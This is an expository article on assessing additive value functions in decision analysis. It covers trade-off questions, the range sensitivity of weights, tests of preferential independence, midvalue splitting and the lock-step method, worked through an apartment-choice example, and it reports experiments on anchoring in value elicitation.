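# Assessing value functions with trade-off questions, and ways to make the questions easier

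## What a value function is and what an assessment must find out

A value function gives each option in a decision a number, with higher numbers for options the person deciding prefers. Decision analysts use value functions when the options differ in several respects at once, as houses, job offers and sites for power stations do. They build the function by asking trade-off questions, in which the person weighs a gain in one respect against a loss in another. The standard method comes from *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter of Keeney and Raiffa (1993), a book first published in 1976. Many people find the questions hard to answer, and researchers have since proposed various easier ones.

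Someone choosing among three apartments might care about three attributes: monthly rent, commute length and distance to the shops. An attribute is a measured feature on which the options differ, with a stated range from a worst level to a best one.

| | Monthly rent | Commute | Distance to shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment A | €1,000 | 9 km | 500 m |
| Apartment B | €790 | 12 km | 500 m |
| Apartment C | €1,230 | 5 km | 100 m |
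| Worst level in the range | €1,500 | 15 km | 500 m |
| Best level in the range | €600 | 5 km | 100 m |

In shorthand, A is (1000, 9, 500), B is (790, 12, 500) and C is (1230, 5, 100). A would dominate a fourth apartment at (1050, 10, 500), because A is cheaper, closer to work and no further from the shops, so the decision maker could cross the fourth one off. But none of A, B and C dominates another. B is the cheapest, C is the closest to both work and the shops, and A lies between them on rent and commute. According to Keeney and Raiffa, when objectives conflict, dominance usually removes a few options, and the decision maker then has to work out how much of one objective to give up for a fixed gain on another.

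A value function V gives each option a number that represents how good the decision maker finds it. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* defines it as a function for which V(x) is at least as large as V(y) exactly when the decision maker finds x at least as good as y. If she is indifferent between two apartments, meaning she finds them equally good, they get the same number. Some sets of preferences have no value function. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then V(A) would have to be larger than V(B), V(B) larger than V(C), and V(C) larger than V(A), which is impossible.

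The condition determines little beyond the order of the apartments. Doubling every number, or squaring the numbers if all are positive, keeps that order, so the new numbers work equally well. An ordering is also of little help with an apartment the decision maker has not yet compared with any other. The analyst (the person or program that asks the questions and computes the scores) therefore needs a function with more structure.

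### The additive form

The usual choice is the additive value function, a weighted sum of one score per attribute:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + w₃v₃(x₃), or in general V(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the option's level on attribute i, and the single-attribute value function vᵢ turns that level into a score. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) sets the score at 0 for the worst level and 1 for the best. The weights wᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. An apartment's value therefore ranges from 0, if it is at the worst level on every attribute, to 1, if it is at the best level on every attribute.

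We can illustrate the formula with two invented sets of weights for rent, commute and shops, assuming for now that each score rises in a straight line across its range.

| | Rent score | Commute score | Shops score | V, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | V, weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

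C wins with the lighter weight on rent and B with the heavier one. With straight-line scores, no weights put A first, because A beats B only if the commute weight is more than 0.78 times the rent weight, and beats C only if it is less than 0.64 times the rent weight. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, points out that an option can be unable to win under any weights even when no single rival dominates it.

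A's rank depends on the assumption that the scores follow straight lines, so the analyst has to get the scores right as well as the weights. Suppose the decision maker cares a great deal about getting the rent down to €1,000 and much less about further savings, so that €1,230 scores 0.45, €1,000 scores 0.8 and €790 scores 0.9. With weights of 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05, A now comes first at 0.70, ahead of B at 0.68 and C at 0.64.

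It is less clear what the size of a gap between two values means. Morton builds his account on strength of preference, the idea that a person can prefer one thing slightly and another strongly, and wants the gaps to reflect it. Smith and Dyer show that an additive value function can exist given only the person's order of preference. On that reading, values of 0.65 for C and 0.48 for B show that the person prefers C, but not how strongly. The order is enough for picking an apartment, but the disagreement matters for how the analyst words questions about a single attribute.

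A value function applies when the decision maker knows what she will get from each option. If an option is a gamble, such as an apartment whose rent may jump next year, the analyst needs a utility function instead. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* explains that gambles are ranked by their average utility over the possible outcomes. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, thought that choices without any uncertainty were extremely rare in practice, but that it was still reasonable to treat a choice as certain when the uncertainty is minor.

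### Why a weight belongs to a range

A weight of 0.5 on rent means that a move from €1,500 to €600 brings half of the total gain between the worst possible apartment and the best possible one. It is easy to misread as "rent is half of what matters". Morton calls a move like the one from €1,500 to €600 a swing, and says that the weight reflects the value of the swing. The weight must therefore change if the swing changes.

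Suppose the analyst scores rent only over the range on offer, from €1,230 down to €790, which is a span of €440 instead of €900. With straight-line scores, the new swing is worth 440/900 of the old one, so its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.24. The weights for the other two swings stay at 0.3 and 0.2. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become 0.33 for rent, 0.40 for the commute and 0.27 for the shops. Rent has gone from the heaviest weight to the second heaviest, although the decision maker's preferences haven't changed. C still has the highest score, with 0.67 against 0.45 for B.

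Now suppose the analyst narrows the rent range and forgets to change the weights. B scores 1 on rent, C scores 0, and the old weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give B a total of 0.59 and C a total of 0.50. The decision maker then chooses the wrong apartment, even though only the rent scale has changed.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives a more extreme example with cars. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. If the analyst spreads that $200 range over the full 0 to 10 scale, the cheapest car, a Cavalier, gets 7.0 points and the next cheapest gets 4.1. Yet the most expensive car, an Accord, beats the Cavalier on everything except price, and hardly anyone would give all that up to save $200. For straight-line scores, the analyst can correct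 the weight by multiplying it by the new range divided by the old range, then rescaling all the weights so that they add up to 1. Monat's corrected weight for price is 0.18, and with it the Accord wins easily.

So the question "How important is rent?" has no answer until someone states the range of rents, though people readily answer it anyway. Morton compares it to asking whether saving money is more important than saving lives, which makes sense only once the amount of money and the number of lives are specified. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to set weights by asking which attribute is more important. The mistake is also natural, since experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* found that people who rate importance directly tend to ignore the range.

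No single range is correct. An analyst can use the worst and best levels among the available options, or wider limits, like the €600 and €1,500 used here, which leave room for apartments that come on the market later. But the range the decision maker has in mind when she answers must be the same one the analyst uses to compute the scores.

### Where the method came from

The theory behind the additive form is conjoint measurement, which economists and psychologists developed in the early 1960s. The founding papers are Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) in economics and a 1964 article by Duncan Luce and John Tukey in psychology. Both dealt with the problem that preferences can't be measured the way a rod can, by laying copies of a standard rod end to end beside it and counting them.

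Conjoint measurement gets round this by using a step on one attribute to measure steps on another. If a certain cut in rent exactly makes up for 3 km of extra commuting, the cut and the 3 km are worth the same to the decision maker. If a further cut, starting from the lower rent, again makes up for the same 3 km, the two cuts are worth the same, even if they differ in euros. By repeating this, the analyst can mark off steps of equal value along the whole range of rents. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe the construction in detail and report that analysts seldom use it in this pure form because it demands so much of the person answering.

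Decision analysts saw a practical tool in the theory. Raiffa's 1969 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, collected several techniques for assessing complex alternatives, with examples from transport planning and medical treatment. His 1976 book with Keeney, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, covered both gambles and certain outcomes. Its preface describes the approach as prescriptive, meaning that it is intended for people of normal intelligence who are willing to think hard about an important problem. It is not a description of how people usually choose or a theory for perfectly rational beings. Much of the later argument over the method is about how far the assumption that people are willing to think hard holds.

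### What the analyst has to establish

Smith and Dyer break the assessment of an additive value function into three tasks:

1. Check that the additive form fits. The weighted sum is legitimate only if the decision maker's trade-offs between some attributes do not depend on the levels of the others.
2. Find the single-attribute value functions, that is, the score of each level of rent, commute and distance to the shops.
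3. Find the weights.

If the additive form fits and the attributes vary continuously, as rent and distance do, only one combination of scores and weights represents a given set of preferences once the analyst has fixed the worst levels at 0 and the best at 1. The practical difficulty is recovering that combination from answers a person can give.

The answers come from two kinds of question. In a matching question the analyst leaves one level blank, and the decision maker fills it in so that two options become equally good. For example: at what rent would an apartment 12 km from work and 500 m from the shops be exactly as good as A? Suppose she says €840. This is her indifference value, and since both apartments are 500 m from the shops, that attribute drops out and leaves an equation:

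w_rent × [v_rent(840) − v_rent(1000)] = w_commute × [v_commute(9) − v_commute(12)]

With straight-line scores, the left side is 0.178 times the rent weight and the right side is 0.3 times the commute weight. The rent weight must then be about 1.7 times the commute weight, which is roughly the ratio of the 0.5 and 0.3 used earlier. Because the three weights add up to 1, there are only two unknowns, so one more matching answer involving the shops would determine all three.

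In a choice question, she says only which of two options she prefers. If the analyst offers her A and B as they stand and she takes B, her answer shows only that the rent weight is more than 1.29 times the commute weight. This is consistent with her matching answer, but also with a ratio of 1.5 or 10. Further choices rule out more of the possible weights. For instance, if she also prefers C to B, that rules out very heavy weights on rent.

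A matching answer therefore carries much more information, provided the decision maker really is indifferent at the value she gives. Bouyssou and Pirlot doubt that she always is, because they regard judgements of indifference as less firmly established than judgements of preference, and imaginary options as harder to think about than real ones. She may know that she would rather have B than A without knowing whether her indifference value is €840 or €870.

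The analyst can also find an indifference value by asking for choices. In Morton's example, a buyer prefers a cheap, cramped flat to an expensive, roomy one. The analyst raises the price of the cheap flat until the buyer no longer prefers it, and takes that price as the indifference point. For the apartments, the analyst would start with B at €790, which she prefers to A, and raise its rent in steps. If she still chooses B at €820 but switches to A at €860, her indifference value lies between those rents, and the analyst has to decide whether a narrower range is worth more questions.

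## Testing whether attributes can be valued separately

The equation built on the €840 answer left out the distance to the shops. Leaving it out is valid only if the decision maker would also have said €840 with both apartments 100 m from the shops, or any other distance. Decision analysts call this condition preferential independence. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) defines it for any group of attributes. A group is preferentially independent of the other attributes if changing the levels of those others never changes how the decision maker ranks options that differ only within the group.

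The analyst can test this for rent and commute in three steps:

1. Fix the shops at 500 m and find two apartments with different rents and commutes that the decision maker finds equally good. Her earlier answer supplies a pair: €1,000 with a 9 km commute, and €840 with a 12 km commute.
2. Move the shops to 100 m for both apartments.
3. Ask whether the two are still equally good.

A yes answer applies only to this pair and these two distances, so a careful analyst tries a few other pairs and distances, especially near the ends of the ranges.

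She might also say no. Suppose she shops on foot on the way home, and finds a long walk much more tiring after a long commute. With the shops at 500 m, cutting the commute from 12 km to 9 km is worth €160 a month to her, but with the shops at 100 m it is worth only €120. Once the shops are close she prefers the €840 apartment, so rent and commute fail the test.

This decision maker still prefers a lower rent, a shorter commute and closer shops in every case, so each attribute passes the test on its own. Only the trade-off between two of them changes. Bouyssou and Pirlot call this single-attribute condition weak independence. It is enough to justify crossing off dominated apartments, but not to justify using a weighted sum.

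### From independence to an additive value function

In an additive value function, a level that two apartments share cancels out when they are compared, so anyone whose preferences fit such a function will pass the test for every group of attributes.

The more useful result runs in the other direction. If there are at least three attributes, and every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest, then an additive value function exists, given some technical conditions. Smith and Dyer, who cite Debreu and Keeney and Raiffa for the theorem, call this property mutual preferential independence. The technical conditions, which Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, set out in full, are roughly these:

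- The decision maker can compare any two apartments, and her preferences never run in a circle.
- Each attribute makes a difference to her in at least some cases (essentiality).
- If an apartment is better than A at a rent of €700 and worse than A at €1,100, some rent in between makes it exactly as good as A (restricted solvability).
- Steps of equal value along an attribute cannot go on forever without passing a given level, so no gain is infinitely larger than another (the Archimedean condition).

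Restricted solvability is less demanding than it may look. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, a firm can invest in software or in cocaine. The condition applies only if the firm would accept the cocaine business at one profit and reject it at another, so it does not require that some level of profit would make the business acceptable.

The condition can still fail when an attribute has only a few levels, such as the number of rooms. Bouyssou and Pirlot construct a ranking of nine options (two attributes with three levels each) that satisfies independence but fits no additive function. Abdellaoui and Gonzales point to extensions of the theorem that need solvability on only some of the attributes, but these extensions are harder to use.

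### Why two attributes need a further condition

If rent and commute are the only attributes, the only groups to test are the single attributes. The decision maker passes if she prefers a lower rent at every commute and a shorter commute at every rent, as nearly everyone does.

Abdellaoui and Gonzales use a graph to show why independence is too weak to guarantee additive values. For rent and commute, the graph would plot value against rent, with a separate curve for each length of commute. If the values are additive, all the curves have the same shape and differ only in height. Independence only prevents the curves from crossing, so the gap between two of them can still widen or narrow.

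The missing condition is known as corresponding trade-offs, or the Thomsen condition. Suppose the decision maker gives two answers:

- €1,000 with 9 km is as good as €840 with 12 km.
- €840 with 6 km is as good as €700 with 9 km.

Her first answer means that going from 12 km to 9 km is worth as much to her as a rent cut from €1,000 to €840. Her second means that going from 9 km to 6 km is worth as much as a cut from €840 to €700. The two steps together, from 12 km to 6 km, should then be worth as much as a cut from €1,000 to €700, so the condition requires her to find €1,000 with 6 km exactly as good as €700 with 12 km.

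Two-attribute independence doesn't require her to agree. She could say that €1,000 with 6 km is as good as €660 with 12 km without ever preferring a higher rent or a longer commute, and without her preferences forming a cycle. But no additive value function fits all three answers.

With a third attribute, the analyst no longer needs to check this condition separately, because the third attribute can act as a common measure. Suppose that moving the shops from 500 m to 320 m exactly makes up for a rent increase from €840 to €1,000, and that each pair of attributes is preferentially independent of the remaining one. Writing apartments as (rent, commute, shops), the argument goes as follows:

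1. (1000, 6, 320) is as good as (840, 6, 500), because the closer shops make up for the higher rent. By her second answer, this is as good as (700, 9, 500).
2. In the same way, (1000, 12, 320) is as good as (840, 12, 500). By her first answer, this is as good as (1000, 9, 500).
3. The first and last apartments in step 2 both cost €1,000. Since commute and shops are independent of rent, they would also be equally good if both cost €700. So (700, 12, 320) is as good as (700, 9, 500).
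4. Steps 1 and 3 both arrive at (700, 9, 500), so (1000, 6, 320) is as good as (700, 12, 320).

So €1,000 with 6 km matches €700 with 12 km, as the condition requires. With three attributes, independence is a much stronger assumption because it covers trade-offs as well as single attributes.

### Checking a few pairs instead of every group

With three attributes, the analyst would have to test six groups (three single attributes and three pairs). With ten attributes, there would be 1,022 groups to test. A theorem that the economist W. M. Gorman published in 1968 makes most of these tests unnecessary.

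Two groups overlap if they share an attribute and neither contains the other. Gorman proved that if each of two overlapping groups is preferentially independent of the attributes outside it, then so are their union, the part they share, each group's unshared part, and the two unshared parts together. Keeney proved the corresponding result for gambles and showed how to link overlapping groups into a chain.

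For the apartments, suppose the analyst tests two of the six groups and finds that rent and commute pass as a pair, and that commute and shops do too. The other four groups then pass without being tested. The commute passes alone because it is in both pairs. Rent and shops pass separately and as a pair because each is in only one of the tested pairs.

Each further attribute needs only one more pair, as long as that pair shares an attribute with an earlier one, so ten attributes need nine pairs. The analyst can also choose pairs that are easy to think about, for example by pairing each of the other attributes with rent so that every question involves money. Larger groups are sometimes more natural. If the attributes are cost and pollution in each of several years, Keeney suggests that the analyst might test all the attributes for one year as a group.

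The theorem reduces the number of groups but doesn't make each test easier. To test one pair out of ten attributes, the analyst has to fix the other eight at one set of levels and then at another, and the decision maker has to keep all of them in mind.

### When attributes fail the test

Some preferences depend so heavily on how attributes are combined that the attributes can't be valued separately. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a meal with two attributes, the main course and the wine. Most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so an analyst can't give red wine a single score to add to the score for the main course. Similarly, someone who likes variety may want steak tomorrow if she eats pizza today, and pizza tomorrow if she eats steak today.

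*Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes a subtler failure at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering consulting firms that wanted to put numbers on its long-term objectives. Most pairs of its twelve attributes seemed to pass the tests. The failure appeared when the planners considered splitting base pay into three attributes: pay for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates for associate. The amount of retained earnings they would give up to raise the candidates' pay depended on the raises for the other two groups. If those raises were large, the planners would give up more for the sake of fairness.

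The planners dealt with this by going back to a single attribute for base pay, because they thought they could keep fairness in mind while judging it. They dropped the ability to attract investment from shareholders because other attributes already covered it. Base pay and incentive pay also overlapped a little in purpose, but after a lot of checking the planners decided that treating them as independent was a reasonable approximation. They also merged two attributes for the retirement plan, which left ten attributes in all.

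More generally, Keeney's *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives* (1981) recommends first finding out why the preferences depend on each other, and then splitting or replacing the attributes. For the meal, the analyst could use the quality of the dish, the quality of the wine and how well the two go together. For the apartments, she could combine the commute and the walk to the shops into one measure of how tiring the daily trip is. That would leave only two attributes, so she would have to check corresponding trade-offs.

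Combining attributes becomes impractical when many of them depend on each other. Deutsch and Malmborg (1982) give an example with eight attributes and five dependent pairs. If the analyst keeps every dependent pair together, one group ends up with five attributes, and few people can rank combinations of five levels. They propose splitting that group into two groups of three that share an attribute, and subtracting the value of the shared attribute once so that it doesn't count twice.

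The other remedy is a function that isn't additive. Multiplying the scores doesn't help, because the logarithm of a product is a sum and ranks the options in the same order (as long as the scores are positive). Abdellaoui and Gonzales list several forms that are more flexible, including the multilinear form, which has a separate term for each product of scores. For the meal, let r be 1 for red wine and 0 for white, and let b be 1 for beef and 0 for fish. Then

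V = 1 − r − b + 2rb

gives 1 to red wine with beef and to white wine with fish, and 0 to the other two meals. The cost is in the number of coefficients. With ten attributes, a full multilinear function can have 1,023 of them where an additive function has ten weights, and the analyst has to get them all from the decision maker's answers.

### How reliable the test is

The most direct experimental evidence supports valuing attributes separately, though the attributes it tested are unusual. Health economists often value a course of health by adding up quality-adjusted life years, which treats the person's health in each year as a separate attribute. Treadwell (1998), in *Tests of Preferential Independence in the QALY Model*, took pairs of health profiles with the same health in some year and tested whether people's preference between them switched when he changed the health in that year. With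 98 people and 30-year profiles, independence held reliably in all 27 tests, and it mostly held in 15 further tests that he had designed to be more sensitive.

However, health in one year is much more like health in another than rent is like commuting, and a preference can weaken a good deal without switching. The decision maker who shops on foot would pass a test of this kind unless the two apartments were nearly equal to begin with. Filko's tests, which used risky choices, supported the quality-adjusted model in the aggregate but less convincingly for individuals. This matters in decision analysis because the analyst usually needs a function for one particular person.

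A decision maker can easily agree that two options are "still equal", because disagreeing means working out a new amount. An analyst can make the test stricter by asking for a new indifference value with the shops at 100 m, without mentioning the earlier €840. But if the decision maker now says €855, it is hard to know whether her trade-off has changed or her answers were never that precise.

A no can be misleading too. In *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, von Winterfeldt (1976) had people match bundles of gasoline and ground beef, or gambles over such bundles, to a standard. He then checked whether the two stayed equal in other contexts. Often they didn't, because people tended to prefer the option they had matched to the standard, whatever the context. He thought that either the original matches were wrong or people's preferences had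 changed after matching. In both cases, the answers would violate independence even if the attributes didn't interact. So if the decision maker says no with the shops at 100 m, the analyst should offer her the original pair at 500 m again. If she no longer finds those two equal either, her first answer may have been wrong.

These tests add trade-off questions to an already long assessment, and many analysts seem to skip them. Smith and Dyer allow for this when they write that the analyst should "confirm (or assume)" mutual preferential independence. One of their examples is a US Air Force study with an additive value function over 134 attributes. Even the shortest chain of pairs would have required 133 tests, but the study describes its method only as "standard decision analysis techniques".

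Skipping the test may often do little harm. According to von Winterfeldt, experiments in the early 1970s typically found correlations above 0.8 between additive scores and people's overall judgements. One explanation is that additive functions approximate many non-additive preferences well. In the apartment example, the walk after work changes the value of 3 km of commuting by €40 a month. With a weight of 0.5 on rent, that changes the score by about 0.02, much less than C's lead of 0.17 over B. But the approximation argument, which von Winterfeldt takes from Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan, depends on more of each attribute being better whatever the levels of the others, which isn't true of choosing wine to go with dinner.

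## Valuing the levels of a single attribute

After testing for independence, or deciding to assume it, the analyst needs to score each rent and each commute. Most of the examples so far have used straight lines, which make every euro saved worth the same whether the rent starts at €1,500 or €700. But a decision maker may value a euro saved more at one rent than at the other. Analysts usually check this with midvalue splitting, a technique from Keeney and Raiffa's book. A midvalue is the level that divides a range into two changes the decision maker values equally.

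### Splitting a range at its midvalues

For rent, the analyst gives €1,500 a score of 0 and €600 a score of 1, and then looks for the rent that should score 0.5. The analyst suggests a rent, say €1,050, and asks:

> "Imagine you could pay less rent by living further from work. Which rent cut would you accept more extra commuting for, from €1,500 to €1,050 or from €1,050 to €600?"

Sun (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, put a similar question to people in an online experiment. If the decision maker picks the cut from €1,050 to €600, that cut is worth more to her than the other, so the analyst shrinks it by suggesting a starting rent below €1,050. At €1,000 she would accept the same amount of extra commuting for either cut, so €1,000 scores 0.5.

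The analyst then splits each half in the same way. The decision maker values the cut from €1,500 to €1,230 as much as the cut from €1,230 to €1,000, so €1,230 scores 0.25. Her midvalue between €1,000 and €600 is €790, which scores 0.75.

The last step is a consistency check. The cuts from €1,230 to €1,000 and from €1,000 to €790 should each be worth a quarter of the whole range, but she has never compared them directly. The analyst asks whether she values them equally. If she doesn't, she revises the €1,000 figure.

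For the commute, the analyst asks her which reduction in distance she would pay more extra rent for. Her midvalue for the whole range is 9 km, and her midvalues for the two halves are 12 km and 7 km. In the check, she agrees that going from 12 km to 9 km is worth as much as going from 9 km to 7 km.

| Score | Monthly rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €1,500 | 15 km |
| 0.25 | €1,230 | 12 km |
| 0.5 | €1,000 | 9 km |
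| 0.75 | €790 | 7 km |
| 1 | €600 | 5 km |

The analyst scores the levels in between by drawing straight lines from one point to the next. For example, a rent of €1,100 falls between €1,230, which scores 0.25, and €1,000, which scores 0.5. It is €130 below €1,230, out of a gap of €230, so it scores 0.25 + 0.25 × 130/230, or about 0.39. Splitting the quarters again would make the curve more precise but require more questions.

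The four rent cuts in the table are worth the same to her, but they shrink from €270 to €230, €210 and €190. A euro saved is therefore worth more to her when the rent is already low. Perhaps any rent near €1,500 would strain her budget so badly that a small cut would hardly help.

The three apartments now have these scores:

| | Rent score | Commute score | Shops score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
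| B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The analyst doesn't need to split the distance to the shops, because each of the three apartments is at one end of that range. With the earlier weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the totals are 0.40 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.63 for C, so the order is the same as with straight-line value functions. As before, A can't come first under any weights.

### Building equal steps with the lock-step method

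Keeney and Raiffa also describe the lock-step method, which marks off equal steps as conjoint measurement does and uses only comparisons between whole options. Wakker and Deneffe, who adapted the technique to gambles, trace it in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (1996) to a "saw-tooth" method that Fishburn described in 1967.

Suppose the analyst chooses the step from 15 km to 10 km on the commute. The first question is what rent would make an apartment 15 km from work as good as one that costs €1,500 and is 10 km away. She says €1,230. The analyst then moves the nearer apartment's rent down to €1,230 and asks again, and so on down the range:

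1. €1,500 with 10 km is as good as €1,230 with 15 km.
2. €1,230 with 10 km is as good as €1,000 with 15 km.
3. €1,000 with 10 km is as good as €790 with 15 km.
4. €790 with 10 km is as good as €600 with 15 km.

Each rent cut makes up for the same 5 km, so all four are worth the same. Together they cover the whole range exactly, so each is worth 0.25, and the scores match those from midvalue splitting. Normally the last step would end short of €600 or go past it, and the analyst would have to estimate the remainder.

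Bouyssou and Pirlot then reverse the method, using a step from the new rent scale to measure the value of the commute. Her first answer showed that cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,230 is worth as much to her as shortening the commute from 15 km to 10 km. The same rent cut would also be worth shortening it from 10 km to about 6.3 km, but a third step would need a commute below the 5 km limit. The curve therefore has only two points between the ends of the commute range. A smaller rent step would give more points, but it would take more questions, and she might find such small differences hard to judge.

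One advantage over midvalue splitting is that the answers also give the ratio of the two attributes' weights, because the method measures both attributes in the same unit. The full rent range is four steps long and the full commute range about 2.4, so the rent weight is about 1.7 times the commute weight.

Its greatest weakness is that errors carry forward, as Bouyssou and Pirlot point out. Suppose her first answer is €1,200 when it should be €1,230. Even if she answers the next two questions perfectly, the sequence continues to €973 and €765 instead of €1,000 and €790. The fourth step then goes past the end of the range. In midvalue splitting, an error in the first midvalue also affects the later ones, but it shrinks by about half because the ends of the range stay fixed.

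Neither method suits an attribute with only a few levels, such as the number of rooms.

Midvalue splitting looks easier overall. It takes three answers and a check for each attribute, and the decision maker can concentrate on one attribute at a time. But whether she can do so depends on how she interprets the question.

### Two readings of a midvalue

The question about rent cuts mentions extra commuting, but a decision maker can easily forget about the commuting and ask herself only which cut is the bigger improvement. Smith and Dyer argue that this is a different question and can have a different answer.

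On the stricter reading, a midvalue splits a range into two changes for which she would give up the same amount of another attribute. For €1,000 to be her midvalue, there must be some longer commute that makes both of these statements true:

- €1,500 with 5 km is as good as €1,000 with 13 km.
- €1,000 with 5 km is as good as €600 with 13 km.

She would accept 8 km of extra commuting for either cut. She has to find the €1,000 and the 8 km together to answer correctly, since changing one changes the other. Smith and Dyer think that almost nobody does this. They know of only one published application of strict midvalue splitting, by Roche, and they suspect that his participants took the easier reading too.

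On the easier reading, a midvalue splits the range into two changes that feel equally good. This relies on strength of preference, and decision theorists call a value function measurable if the differences between its values reflect that strength. Smith and Dyer give the example of a doctor choosing where to work. She rates San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. If her value function is measurable, moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. Direct rating like this also works for attributes that an analyst can't split, such as cities or numbers of rooms.

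Dyer and Smith came to the subject through a disagreement, which their article recounts. They were reviewing the Air Force study with 134 attributes, and Dyer described its value function as measurable. Smith objected that the study never mentioned measurability, and that mutual preferential independence was enough. Dyer agreed that this condition guarantees an additive value function, but argued that analysts who assess each attribute separately, without explicit trade-offs, are implicitly assuming measurability.

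Their worked example shows what can go wrong. A person values a life by multiplying together her quality of life, the square root of the number of years she lives, and a term for how much she consumes each year. Quality runs from 0.2 to 1. Her preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence, so an additive value function exists.

If the analyst asks her for the midvalue of quality and she thinks only about the size of each improvement, she will say 0.6, halfway between 0.2 and 1. On the strict reading, the midvalue is 0.447, because she would give up the same number of years for the improvement on each side of it. Starting from a life of 50 years, she would give up 40 years either to raise her quality from 0.2 to 0.447 or to raise it from 0.447 to 1. Starting from 45 years, she would give up 36 for either improvement, so the midvalue would still be 0.447.

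The answer of 0.6 leads to a straight-line score for quality, on which going from 0.2 to 0.447 is worth 0.31 and going from 0.447 to 1 is worth 0.69. She would give up the same 40 years for either improvement, but the second counts for more than twice as much as the first whatever weights are chosen. An additive function built on these scores can therefore put her options in the wrong order.

The easier reading fails here because an improvement in health feels larger to her when she has more years in which to enjoy it. The condition that rules this out is difference independence, which requires that an improvement on one attribute feels equally large whatever the levels of the others. Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, developed the theory for functions of this kind. As Smith and Dyer summarise it, an additive function is measurable if three things hold:

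- The attributes are mutually preferentially independent.
- At least one attribute is difference independent of the others.
- Strength of preference agrees with preference. If she prefers x to y, then going from some worse option to x must be a bigger improvement than going from that option to y.

For the apartments, the analyst could ask the decision maker whether a rent cut from €1,500 to €1,000 would be as big an improvement with a 15 km commute as with a 5 km one. If she says yes, both here and for other cuts and distances, she can ignore the commute when she splits the rent range.

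Some theorists reject questions like this. The economist Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if someone asked him to compare the strengths of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant. The objection is serious because no choice between options could show that one improvement is bigger than another. Smith shared some of this scepticism and proposed using willingness to pay instead. If the doctor finds $100,000 in Los Angeles as good as $120,000 in Ann Arbor, Los Angeles is worth $20,000 more to her. The analyst can price every other attribute the same way and add up the amounts, without asking her to compare strengths of preference.

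Dyer replied that the sums are valid only if the $20,000 doesn't depend on her salary, which means assuming difference independence after all. This condition also requires value to rise linearly with money, which is too restrictive for many people. The decision maker in the apartment example would violate it. For a commute of 10 km instead of 15 km, she would pay €270 more if the alternative cost €1,230, but only €190 more if it cost €600.

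Smith conceded the point, and both recommend that analysts check difference independence as well as preferential independence. If the check fails, the analyst has to go back to explicit trade-offs or choose different attributes. Dyer added that in his experience people are quite willing to compare improvements. This supports using the easier reading, but it doesn't answer Machina's objection, since people can willingly answer a question that has no clear meaning.

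### How the starting point affects the answers

In the rent example, the analyst first suggested €1,050. A different first suggestion might have led to a different midvalue, because people tend to stay too close to the first number they hear. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) tested for it with an online experiment about renting an apartment.

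The participants considered studios that differed only in rent, from €700 to €1,500, and in commute, from 5 km to 20 km. Anchoring can affect weights too, so the researchers first made the weights equal. They asked each participant to compare a studio with the best rent and the worst commute to one with the worst rent and the best commute. A participant who preferred one of them was asked to worsen its best level until the two were equally good, and the researchers used the narrower range from then on. Going from the worst level to the best was then worth the same on both attributes, so both weights were 0.5.

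Next, the researchers set a third apartment's level on one attribute at random, and the participant chose the level on the other attribute that made it as good as the first two. Since the first two apartments each had a value of 0.5, the third should also have had a value of 0.5.

The next task was midvalue splitting, for which participants were randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups answered questions about two suggested midvalues before naming their own, and the fifth named one straight away. The table gives each group's average midvalue as a position in the range, from 0 (the lowest rent or shortest commute) to 1 (the highest rent or longest commute).

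| Suggested midvalues | Suggested rents | Rent midvalue | Commute midvalue | Value of third apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | €860, €1,020 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| None | none | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Low, then high | €860, €1,340 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| High, then low | €1,340, €860 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Both high | €1,340, €1,180 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

On the full range of rents, 0.42 corresponds to €1,036 and 0.49 to €1,092. This difference of €56 seems modest given that the opening suggestions were €480 apart. The gap between the low and high groups was statistically clear for both attributes, though smaller for the commute. All the averages are below 0.5, so the typical participant, like the decision maker in the apartment example, valued savings more when the rent was already low.

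The researchers made the same two suggestions whatever the participant said. In a real interview, an analyst would adjust each suggestion to the last answer and continue until the decision maker agreed. This could weaken the effect, because the suggestions would move towards her midvalue, or strengthen it, because she might agree too early and would never have to name a number herself.

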